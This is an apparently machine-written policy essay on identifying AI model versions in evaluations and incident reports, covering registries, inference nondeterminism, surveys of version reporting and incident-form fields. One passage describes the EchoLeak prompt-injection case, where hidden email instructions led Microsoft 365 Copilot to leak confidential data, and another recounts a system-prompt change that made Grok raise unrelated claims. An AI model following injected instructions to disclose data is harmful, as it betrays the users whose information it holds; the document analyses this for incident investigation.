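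Registration at this level would have to be automatic. Qian reports that China's review of a newly developed model takes two to five months, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the authorities test such models directly, in several rounds. A developer that releases new versions every few weeks could not wait that long for each one. McKernon and colleagues ask only for information, not approval, so their registry could let the developer assign the suffix itself and file the short entry as part of the release. The government would still control the main codes. The CVE system delegates numbering in a similar way.

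The burden on developers would then be modest for ordinary releases. It would rise if a company tested several versions on different users at once, because each version would need its own suffix and the company would have to return the right one with every response. Customers who fine-tune a model also create new weights. Sending all of those through a national registry would be impractical, but customers could cite the original model's registry code and describe their changes, much as staff at Peking University do on their form.

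The government's costs would depend largely on how often buyers checked the registry. A registry that had to answer a query for every API call would need a large and very reliable computer service, and an outage could interrupt thousands of products. The digital certificates that McKernon and colleagues propose could reduce the load, since a buyer's software can verify a certificate by itself. The software would then need to query the registry only occasionally, to check whether officials had suspended the version.

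Developers would probably object most to the loss of secrecy. McKernon and colleagues would let the public see only whether a developer had registered a model. People would also need a public list of suffixes and dates to tell when each version appeared and in what order. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish dated names for many of their models, so the list would reveal little about those, but it would reveal more about changes that companies now make without announcing them. Testers and incident investigators most need to know about those changes, so a registry meant for attribution should publish the list even if it keeps everything else confidential.

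Smaller models are harder to cover. Only a small fraction of the models in Every Eval Ever could plausibly exceed the thresholds. Lowering the thresholds would bring in thousands of university groups and hobbyists, who have no compliance departments and few customers to check on them. For open models, a commit hash or checksum already identifies the weights exactly, so evaluation and incident databases could accept either one in place of a registry code, though this would still leave out small closed models.

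Even a suffix would identify only the weights that the developer registered. It wouldn't change when OpenAI fixed how GPT-6 Sol processed images, and a provider could return the wrong identifier by mistake or on purpose. Hadfield acknowledges that outsiders who test a proprietary model through an API can't easily tell whether the developer later modifies it or which model received a particular prompt.

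Lawmakers may also decide against regulating individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or their uses. Such a law would remove the main reason for a national model registry, but it could still require each large developer to number its releases, publish the list and return the number with every response. Testers and incident reporters could then copy that number for the most widely used models, even without a national registry.

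## The case that the model version alone explains too little

A registry code or a checksum identifies a model's weights, but not the serving configuration or the system around them. People who want records of the whole system argue that naming the exact version does not guarantee that others can reproduce an evaluation score or that an incident report explains what caused the harm.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, show how much the surrounding system can matter. An agent consists of a model and its scaffolding, the code that passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Batzner and colleagues list these scores for two Anthropic models on CORE-Bench Hard, a test for agents:

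| Model | With Claude Code scaffolding | With CORE-Agent scaffolding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The newer Opus 4.5 does far better than the older Opus 4.1 on this test when both run with Claude Code, but worse when both run with CORE-Agent. Someone who knew only the model versions couldn't say which one was better at the test.

### An experiment with identical requests

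The same model can answer the same question differently, even without any scaffolding. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) report how often this happens, which they discovered while preparing a different study. They wanted to test whether a language model could read part of another model's working and tell if the final answer would be right. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to the pass marks their judge model had to meet. The judge failed twice, so they published the failure and never ran the main study.

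In the first attempt, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, `qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26`, read the first part of each solution and estimated the probability that its answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session. The probabilities typically moved by less than 0.01, well within the limit, but the ranking of the four solutions changed a great deal. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the typical agreement was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90.

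In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang waited at least 24 hours and then resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte. They required the complete ranking to match in 99% of cases, but it matched in only 78%.

The two attempts produced 52,988 logged requests, including failed and discarded ones. That count measures how thoroughly Zhu and Zhang kept records, and they warn against treating it as the sample size. The two results are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

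All 100 repeated requests reached the provider and returned answers in the right format, with the same model name as the day before. To test whether something had changed overnight, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests ten more times over two days. Two rounds from the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and two rounds from different days on 80.0%. A further test over five days gave almost the same result. Waiting overnight made no measurable difference to how much the answers varied.

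They then sent the requests to four providers. The last column of the table shows whether each provider returned a system fingerprint and whether the fingerprint changed.

| Model | Typical same-day agreement | System fingerprint |
|---|---:|---|
| `deepseek-v4-flash` | 87.9% | One value throughout |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| `qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26` | 77.5% | None |
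| `mistral-small-2603` | 74.0% | None |

The fingerprints didn't predict which answers would match. Pairs of OpenAI answers agreed 85.4% of the time when their fingerprints were the same and 88.4% of the time when their fingerprints differed. About one in eight of DeepSeek's rankings changed, although its fingerprint, which included the software build, numerical precision and date, stayed the same. A constant fingerprint therefore doesn't mean the answers will repeat, though Baltes and colleagues' advice to report the fingerprint is still reasonable.

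Reported settings can also mislead, because a provider's API may not apply them as documented. While preparing the test, Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider's documentation misdescribed how its API handled a setting or field. In one, a supposedly firm limit on answer length had no effect, and the model exceeded it 39-fold.

### How other people's requests can change an answer

None of this requires the provider to have swapped the model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, the main cause is the way providers process requests in groups. It works like this:

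1. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.
2. To save time and money, a provider processes requests that arrive together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.
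3. The software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding.
4. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. When two words are almost tied, it can change which one comes first.
5. The model chooses each later word partly on the basis of the earlier ones, so a single different word can lead to a different answer.

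Many evaluators try to avoid random variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely word. Results can still vary when rounding changes which word is most likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" came first by 46.65% to 46.64%.

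Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores vary with hardware and batch size. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on two types of chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes, which made twelve combinations. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the mathematics competition AIME 2024. At the 16-bit precision that most people use, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, but the variation disappeared at 32-bit precision.

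The 9-point figure is unusually high, partly because AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points. On MATH500, a larger test, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Scores for the two models that weren't trained for long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even on AIME. Reasoning models' scores vary more because the models write much longer answers, which gives small differences more time to grow.

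Hosted models vary as well. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) used APIs to run five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have given the same answers every time. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs.

Engineers know how to fix most of this, but the fixes need more computing resources. Running a model at 32-bit precision roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and got identical answers in 1,000 runs of one model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%.

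*LLM-42* (2026) objects that this method slows down every request, including those from customers who don't need repeatable answers, and suggests that this is why people mostly use it for debugging and verification. It proposes checking only the requests that need to be repeatable. *BlockLock* (November 2026) instead fixes the batch size, but still describes current serving systems as not reproducible in practice. For now, an evaluator who uses an ordinary commercial API should expect some variation.

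### Three levels of snapshot identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation should state how firmly it identifies the model, on a scale from L0 to L2:

| Level | What the evaluator can identify | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name only | How the endpoint behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has fixed | The weights are the same, but answers may vary |
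| L2 | A checksum of weights the evaluator runs, plus the hardware type, the software version and software designed to give repeatable answers | Answers should repeat much more closely, but the evaluator has to check |

Zhu and Zhang tested L2 with an open model on their own server, using software meant to make the batch size irrelevant. Excluding badly formatted answers, 98.7% of the rankings matched when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89.3% matched when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. This was one model on one machine, but it shows that even very complete records don't guarantee identical answers, and that a busy server can produce about as much disagreement as the commercial providers did. Zhu and Zhang can't say whether batching caused the disagreement at those providers, because outsiders can't see how busy the servers are.

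The scale is useful because it separates two problems. Moving from L0 to L1 identifies the weights behind a result, and moving from L1 to L2 makes the result easier to repeat. But the boundary between L0 and L1 needs a clearer definition. Zhu and Zhang put their own two attempts at L0, even though they requested a dated Qwen snapshot. An evaluator who used `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` might not know which level to report.

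### How far the ranking task exaggerates the problem

The 78% figure would be alarming if it meant that 22% of ordinary test answers change from one day to the next. It doesn't. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and Zhu and Zhang counted the whole ranking as different if a single pair changed places. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap between neighbours. The same 100 repeated requests look much more stable by other measures:

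| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| The complete ranking of ten | 78% |
| The solution ranked first | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 98.6% |

Zhu and Zhang chose the strictest measure before they saw the data and rightly kept to it. But someone who only needs the judge's first choice should expect it to change about 5% of the time on this task.

The first attempt exaggerates the problem even more. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the judge had little to rank. The estimated probabilities of the two closest solutions in a group typically differed by less than a billionth, far less than the judge's estimates varied from one reading to the next. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task created these near-ties, and that judges comparing clearly different answers may do much better.

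Their results are therefore good evidence that a dated name doesn't guarantee identical answers, but a poor guide to how much an ordinary accuracy score will vary. The studies by Yuan, Atıl and their colleagues are a better guide because they measured accuracy directly. They suggest that a one- or two-point difference between models on a single run often means very little.

### Rerunning published results with the same models

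Repeating an evaluation can go wrong for reasons other than serving. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks from the HELM harness and compared the new scores with the published ones, question by question. Most scores matched, but some mismatches had surprising causes.

On one benchmark of paired product listings, the new and published runs each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering but shared none of them. HELM picks the questions from a table using a fixed random seed, which should select the same rows every time. But a newer version of pandas, a widely used data-processing library, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed selected different products. Anyone who matched the results by question number would have compared answers to different questions.

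On a reasoning benchmark, all of Pythia's published answers were blank and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the harness's settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut off everything after it before scoring. The published run had apparently gone through a hosting company, Together AI. Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves and got answers that weren't blank, some of them correct. Nearly all the rows in their database lack information about which platform was used.

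On a third benchmark, which tests factual knowledge, about 92% of each model's scores agreed. The disagreement is much easier to explain here, because the benchmark's settings deliberately make the answers random.

A more exact model name wouldn't have revealed the cause in any of these cases. Batzner and colleagues found the causes because they had the individual questions, answers and settings. In the first two cases, they also had to examine HELM's own files and software.

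### What investigators need to explain an agent's failure

Incidents raise the same problem in a harder form, because an investigator has to explain one particular event. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** come from the way the developer built the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model.
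- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task. The user's request may be unclear, a tool may be broken or have too much access, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent does. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think as people do.

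These causes often combine. In 2025, researchers discovered a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Copilot's scaffolding failed to block the instructions (a system factor), and the attacker had put them in the inbox (a contextual factor). Copilot also made a cognitive error, but public information doesn't show which one. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway.

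The weakness, known as EchoLeak, has a CVE identifier, but neither that identifier nor the exact model version would explain why Copilot followed the email's instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts that passed between Copilot's components, any reasoning the model wrote down, and a description of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

Some incidents may not involve the weights at all. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. An incident report that gave only Grok's model version would have misled investigators.

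Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in the incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it:

| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Parts that reveal nothing private | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the other components, with times |
| System details | The exact model and system version, public documentation and basic settings | Training details, safety measures and a log of changes |
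| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back and any errors |

A full record of the incident would be far more useful than a version number alone, but it is much harder to get. Logs can contain private conversations and trade secrets, and there is no secure system for sharing them between organisations. Companies also delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If an incident comes to light six months later, the record may no longer exist. Even if a model's written reasoning survives, it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

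### Why the version is still necessary

Supporters of version identifiers can accept nearly all of this. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model and system version in every incident report, because investigators can't reconstruct an incident without it. It also lets them group incidents that involve the same system. Unlike a full log, a version identifier reveals nothing about the user, so a company can keep it indefinitely at almost no cost.

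In evaluations, random variation is also much easier to deal with than an unknown version, because evaluators can repeat the test and average the results. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 runs of their least stable model on AIME at the usual precision, the average score still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across hardware setups and batch sizes. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4. Zhu and Zhang estimate from a simulation that combining five rankings into one would raise exact agreement from about 80% to 98%, and that combining nine would raise it to 99.9%.

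Repeating a test doesn't help if nobody knows which version answered. A thousand runs through an alias give a precise score for an unidentified model. If the provider points the alias to a different version halfway through, the average describes neither version.

Averaging repeated runs removes only random variation. If a harness cuts off every answer at the first line break, the model will score zero however many times someone repeats the test. Averaging can't remove the effect of scaffolding either, since Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent are different systems. The record therefore has to include the harness and scaffold alongside the model version.

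The HELM comparison shows why reports need both the exact model version and a record of how the model was run. After Batzner and colleagues had accounted for the product listings, the blank answers and the random settings, some scores still differed, mostly for Pythia. They suspected the serving software but couldn't rule out a difference in the weights. If both sides had recorded a checksum of the weights, the researchers could have settled that question immediately and concentrated on how each side had run the model.

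## How often published evaluations name the exact version

All three remedies are based on the belief that evaluations often leave out the model version. Researchers in medicine, computer security and software engineering have tested that belief by checking large numbers of papers for the version. Nearly every paper names a model, but in most of the counts only a minority identify it precisely. How large that minority is depends heavily on what the reviewers accept as a version.

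### Medical studies

The clearest count comes from radiology. Suh and colleagues searched two medical databases and found 246 studies of language models in radiology published between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 68 (27.6%) gave the exact version, and 88 (35.8%) gave the date the researchers used the model.

The review doesn't define "exact version", but its other figures show that a model number alone didn't count as one. GPT-4 appears 153 times in the tally of tested models, so if "GPT-4" had counted as an exact version, far more than 68 studies would have met the criterion.

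A date can partly make up for a missing version, but at least 110 of the 246 radiology studies (45%) gave neither. Sixty-eight studies gave a version and 88 gave a date. Among the 93 studies that dealt with radiology reports, 20 gave both, so at most 136 of the 246 gave a version or a date.

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Only one of the 137 studies it reviewed (0.7%) fully described the version of the model. The studies covered chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence, and came from a search on 27 October 2023.

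Much of the gap between 27.6% and 0.7% probably comes from what each review counted as naming the version. Huo and colleagues add in a footnote that 59 of the ChatGPT studies stated the model number, 3.5 or 4. If that were enough, the share would be 43%. Reviewers have much less room to disagree about whether a study gives the date of its queries, and the shares that did were similar, at 39.4% in the chatbot review and 35.8% in radiology. This suggests that the two sets of studies were not so different.

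In the 59 studies, the researchers named the model family but not the snapshot. In the other 76 ChatGPT studies, they didn't even report whether the answers came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some of those answers could only have come from GPT-3.5, because OpenAI didn't add GPT-4 to ChatGPT until March 2023, but a reader would need the test date to know which ones.

Some of these researchers could not have named the snapshot because the chat window didn't show it. Nearly all the health-advice studies (135 of 137) tested ChatGPT, and only 62 of the 246 radiology studies mentioned using an API. The counts therefore measure how much information readers lack, without showing how much of it the researchers knew and left out.

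### Security papers

Computer scientists are more likely to use APIs or run models themselves, so they should find it easier to name the version. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do, as part of a review of 72 papers for nine common flaws. The papers, all on language models and security, came from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper separately, then discussed their differences and took the hardest cases to a larger group.

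The most common of the nine flaws is "model ambiguity", which means that a paper omits details needed to identify the model precisely, such as its identifier, snapshot, commit or level of quantisation. The reviewers found this flaw throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and in part of another nine (12.5%). At most ten papers (14%) identified every model precisely.

None of the 62 papers affected by model ambiguity acknowledged it. Researchers were more willing to discuss another weakness. Of the 15 papers that used a language model to label data without checking the labels, nine discussed the issue. Evertz and colleagues conclude that few researchers are aware of model ambiguity, which seems right. This is mildly encouraging for people who favour fuller reporting, since a checklist can fix a lack of awareness.

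### Papers on multi-step systems

Many evaluations now test a pipeline that combines a language model with other parts, such as a search tool or a second model that grades the answers. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on such systems. For 20 of the papers, they also tried to work out the complete evaluation setup from the paper and its appendix, without looking at any released code.

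None of the 20 papers fully specified the main model; 18 specified it partly and two not at all. A typical comment in the audit reads "Model named, no version". The auditors did not open the code, where researchers often put the model's identifier in a configuration file, so the result might have been better if they had. The two graders agreed less often about the model than about any other item, so the split between "partly" and "not at all" is a little uncertain.

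The same audit gives some support for keeping records of the whole system. Pattnayak and Bhatia judged that missing details about the model prevented them from reconstructing the evaluation in only 10% of cases. Missing information about randomness, such as the number of runs, did so in 80%, and missing prompts in 60%. However, the 10% represents two of the 20 papers, the same number that had no usable description of the model, so the auditors apparently accepted a model name without a version as sufficient. If they had required a version, missing model details would have been an obstacle in all 20.

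The audit also covered the models that grade other models' answers. Across all 55 papers, 27% gave no usable details of the grader.

### Software engineering papers

The largest survey of papers, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), appears to give a more favourable result. It examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, along with any code and data their authors had shared, and found versioning faults in 206 (32.2%).

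The 32.2% figure can't be converted into a share of papers that name the model version, because the category covers more than models. A paper has a versioning fault if it uses any dataset, model or piece of software without a clear version. It could name the exact snapshot of GPT-4o and still be marked down for a software package with no version number. The survey gives "latest" as its example of an ambiguous model identifier, so it may also be more lenient about models than the security review. If the survey's reviewers accepted a plain family name such as GPT-4, many of the papers they passed would have failed the test that Evertz and colleagues used.

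In the survey, version details were missing more often from papers whose materials were already hard to obtain. Readers of 230 papers faced legal or practical barriers to the materials, such as a proprietary API or a restrictive licence. Of these papers, 100 (43.5%) also had versioning faults, compared with 106 of the other 410 (25.9%).

Some conferences award badges to papers whose authors share their materials, and for the higher badges reviewers also try to run the code. These badges don't guarantee that a reader can tell which versions the researchers used. In 2025, 17 of the 34 papers with badges had versioning faults, compared with 52 of the 135 without. The rate may be higher for papers with badges partly because their authors shared more code in which to find faults.

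### Why one database gives both 27% and 98%

The Every Eval Ever database makes it possible to count individual results instead of papers. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of its fields is filled in. The model name is required and appears in 100% of records. The inference platform, the service through which the tester reached the model, is optional. The 31 reporting formats give it in an average of 27% of their rows, but across the whole database it is missing or marked "unknown" in 98% of rows.

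Both figures are correct. The researchers got 27% by calculating a percentage for each format and averaging the 31 percentages, so a format with a handful of results counted as much as one with thousands. They got 98% by counting every row equally.

The two methods can give very different figures. Suppose one source has 900 results and never names the platform, while another has 100 results and always names it. Averaging the two sources' rates gives 50%, but only 10% of the 1,000 results name a platform.

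One source dominates the real database even more. The website alphaXiv supplied 162,616 of its roughly 230,000 runs, or 71%. Only about 2,400 runs in the database have a platform recorded, so even if all of them came from alphaXiv, they would make up fewer than 2% of alphaXiv's runs. Some much smaller sources regularly record the platform, which raises the average across formats but hardly affects the total.

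The 98% is more relevant to someone picking a result from the database, who should expect the platform to be missing. The 27% is more useful for judging how well the different formats record the platform. Neither figure purely measures poor reporting, because a researcher who ran the model on her own computer has no platform to name.

The best clue to the version in the database is the model name, since the platform doesn't identify it either. Batzner and colleagues list the 24 most frequently tested models, and none of the names includes a date. The most common, "GPT-4o", has 4,443 runs, which could have come from any of at least three snapshots. An undated name is less of a problem for an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the name alone may be enough to find the right files. No one has published a figure for how many of the database's 22,235 model names identify a single version,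 but anyone could work it out because the database is public.

### Developers' own results and leaderboards

None of these surveys measures how often AI developers give the exact version when they publish results for their own models, or how often leaderboards do. This gap is serious because many people judge models by launch announcements or rankings, not journal articles. OpenAI's note on o3-pro shows that developers sometimes leave the version out, but one example can't show how often.

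Every Eval Ever could help fill the gap, since it labels results that come from developers and includes many leaderboards. For instance, it has 27,444 runs from Hugging Face and 8,104 from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. But anyone counting how many results name the exact version should check the original pages. Batzner and colleagues describe the model names on a leaderboard run by the ARC Prize as "often informal", and their software tidies those names as it imports them. A count based on the tidied names could make the leaderboard look more precise than it is.

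### Whether reporting has improved

Suh and colleagues split their radiology studies at 25 July 2024, the day the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared online. If the checklist had quickly changed reporting, a larger share of the later studies should have given the model version.

| What the study gave | Before 25 July 2024 (124 studies) | From 25 July 2024 (122 studies) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact model version | 33 (26.6%) | 35 (28.7%) |
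| Date of access | 46 (37.1%) | 42 (34.4%) |
| Full prompts | 64 (51.6%) | 37 (30.3%) |

The share with an exact version rose by about two percentage points, well within what chance alone would produce (p = 0.71). The share with a date fell by a similar amount, also within chance. The researchers also looked for a gradual trend in version reporting within each period and found none.

Far fewer of the later studies gave their full prompts, although more gave examples. The drop in full prompts was the only change in the table too large to attribute to chance. Authors in this field were not steadily becoming more thorough as they gained experience with language models.

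The comparison is a weak test of checklists, however. With about 120 studies in each group, it could easily miss a moderate improvement. A rough 95% range for the change in version reporting, calculated from the counts, runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 13. The second period was also probably too short for many authors to have seen the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist before they submitted. The checklist, which Suh and colleagues also used as a standard, came out seven weeks into that period. The result is most useful as a baseline for a similar count of papers from 2026, which would be a much fairer test.

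Siddiq and colleagues found versioning faults in about 26% of software engineering papers from 2020 to 2023, 39.0% in 2024 and 40.8% in 2025. The rise could reflect worse reporting, a change in the kind of paper sampled, or both. The earlier papers came from a broad literature review that included journals, conferences and preprints, whereas the later ones came mostly from three top conferences.

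In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Hort and colleagues (2025) read 177 papers from three years of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They recorded whether each paper described the settings with which the model generated its answers.

| Year | Papers that gave generation settings | Papers that used a commercial model |
|---|---:|---:|
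| 2023 | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| 2024 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 30 of 55 (55%) |
| 2025 | 52 of 90 (58%) | 66 of 90 (73%) |

This is the best evidence of improvement in any of the surveys, but it concerns settings, not versions. A paper can report the temperature and still identify the model only as "GPT-4". Some of the rise may come from a change in which models the papers used. About a third used CodeBERT in 2023, but only 13% did by 2025. CodeBERT is an older model that analyses code and doesn't generate text, so papers that used it may have had no generation settings to report.

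Naming the exact version matters more as commercial models become more common. Researchers can usually go back to an open model's files, but Williams and colleagues point out that companies often retire commercial models when newer ones arrive.

Reviewers who check papers for transparency don't always check the version. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026) graded eight recent chatbot studies on how fully they reported their prompts and settings. Their table lists five of the eight as using "ChatGPT 4.0", which combines a product name with the number of a model family.

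### Why the percentages can't be combined

The table shows why it would be a mistake to average these results into a single figure for how often evaluations name the version.

| Sample | Period | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 246 radiology studies | November 2022 to December 2024 | Exact version given | 27.6% |
| 137 health-advice studies | Up to October 2023 | Version fully described | 0.7% |
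| 72 security papers | 2023 to 2024 | Too little detail to identify the model | 73.6%, plus 12.5% in part |
| 20 pipeline papers | Drawn from 2022 to 2025 | Main model fully specified | 0% |
| 640 software engineering papers | 2020 to 2025 | Any dataset, model or software without a clear version | 32.2% |
| 177 ICSE papers | 2023 to 2025 | Generation settings given | 50.3% |
| About 230,000 results in Every Eval Ever | Collected by May 2026 | Platform missing or unknown | 98% |

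Some of these percentages measure good reporting and others measure faults. Some aren't about the model version at all. Even the two medical reviews, which look similar, don't combine well, because the total depends more on the choice of definition than on what the authors wrote. Adding them gives 69 of 383 studies, or 18%, but the total would be 127, or 33%, if the health-advice studies only had to state the model number.

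Some papers would also count more than once, because both software engineering surveys include papers from ICSE 2025 and the security review draws on the same conference in earlier years. Siddiq and colleagues checked the shared code, which might name a version that the paper omits, while Pattnayak and Bhatia relied on each paper and its appendix for their 20 cases.

Four groups of reviewers checked whether a reader could tell exactly which model the researchers had used, and each found that in most papers a reader could not. The failure rate was 72% in radiology, 99% in health advice, and between 74% and 86% in security, and all 20 of the pipeline papers failed. The reviewers worked in different fields and applied different rules, so one unusually strict definition is unlikely to explain the pattern. Most of the papers came out before 2025, so the rate among evaluations published in 2026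 could be higher or lower.

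## What incident databases and reporting laws record about the model

Evaluators often have the exact model version in a log, even when they don't publish it. People who write incident reports seldom have such a log, and can report only what they know and what the form asks for.

### What each form asks for

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the fields in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository as of September 2024. The AI Incident Database recorded the system's alleged developer, its deployer and those it had harmed, but had no field for the system's name. AIAAIC had fields for the system's name, technology and purpose. Neither had a field for the version, and Agarwal and Nene proposed a common set of fields that includes one.

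Two other proposals would have reports include the version of the model itself. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems, and the European standards body ETSI chose the scheme as the basis for a standard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing frameworks and provides a template for incidents of every kind. The table compares these proposals with the two databases and the main official schemes.

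| Record | Who reports | What it asks about the system or model | Version field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (September 2024) | Anyone | Alleged developer and deployer | No |
| AIAAIC (September 2024) | Anyone | System name, technology, purpose, developer and deployer | No |
| OECD framework of 29 criteria | Anyone whose authority or organisation adopts it | Context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | None mentioned by Sidhu and colleagues |
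| EU draft form for high-risk systems | The system's provider or deployer | Registration number, system name, model, serial number | Yes, for software and firmware |
| Commitment 9 of the EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | "The model involved" | No separate item |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, and the public | Whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model | No |
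| Security scheme by Bieringer and colleagues | Organisations reporting an attack | Model type, version, weights, system prompt | Yes |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Developers, deployers, users and others | Model name, version, release date, architecture | Yes, apparently compulsory |

The variety partly reflects a disagreement about what incident reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a report can be meant to explain an incident's cause, or only to help an authority decide which incidents to investigate. The OECD's framework focuses on how people were using a system. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would instead collect technical documents, including the model card, a developer's published summary of a model. A model card might identify the version, but only if the developer wrote a new one for each version.

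Answers in a "model version" field can still be imprecise. Bieringer and colleagues ask for a "high level identifier" sufficient to identify the specific version, and give `Llama3.2:1B` as an example. But Meta released that model in two forms, one of them with extra training to follow instructions, so the example fits two sets of weights. The next field in the scheme is for a link to the weights or the files themselves, which would identify the exact set.

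The same scheme includes a sample comment in which an attack works on a model called ABC1.3 but fails on ABC1.2 and ABC1.4. A report that named only "ABC1" would alarm people whose version was safe, and anyone who tested the attack on the wrong version would conclude that the report was false.

Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve experts what a reporting scheme should contain. Half suggested the type of model, and a quarter suggested the exact version. The experts were naming whatever came to mind, so the others may not have objected to including the version.

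### The EU form for high-risk systems identifies a product

The EU's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has fields for the most identifiers of the official forms. These are the system's registration number in the EU database, its brand or trade name, its model, its catalogue, serial and batch numbers, and its software and firmware versions.

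These fields would suit a hospital scanner better than a chatbot. "Model" probably means a product model, not an AI model, because it appears next to "catalogue/reference number" on the form. For a scanner with built-in AI, the software version may well determine the weights. But a company that sells version 4.1 of a recruitment tool, which sends job applications to `gpt-4o` through an API, could correctly enter "4.1" without revealing which GPT-4o snapshot the tool used when it rejected an applicant. The company could add the snapshot in the free-text description, but the form has no specific field for it.

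The form isn't in use yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the Commission was still presenting the form as a draft in May 2026. The reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties on high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The duty to report incidents presumably moves with them, since it applies only to high-risk systems. That leaves the Commission time to add a field for the underlying AI model.

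### What developers of general-purpose models report in Europe

A separate reporting duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) leaves these models out because their developers report to the EU's AI Office under a different article of the Act. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose Commitment 9 lists what to report.

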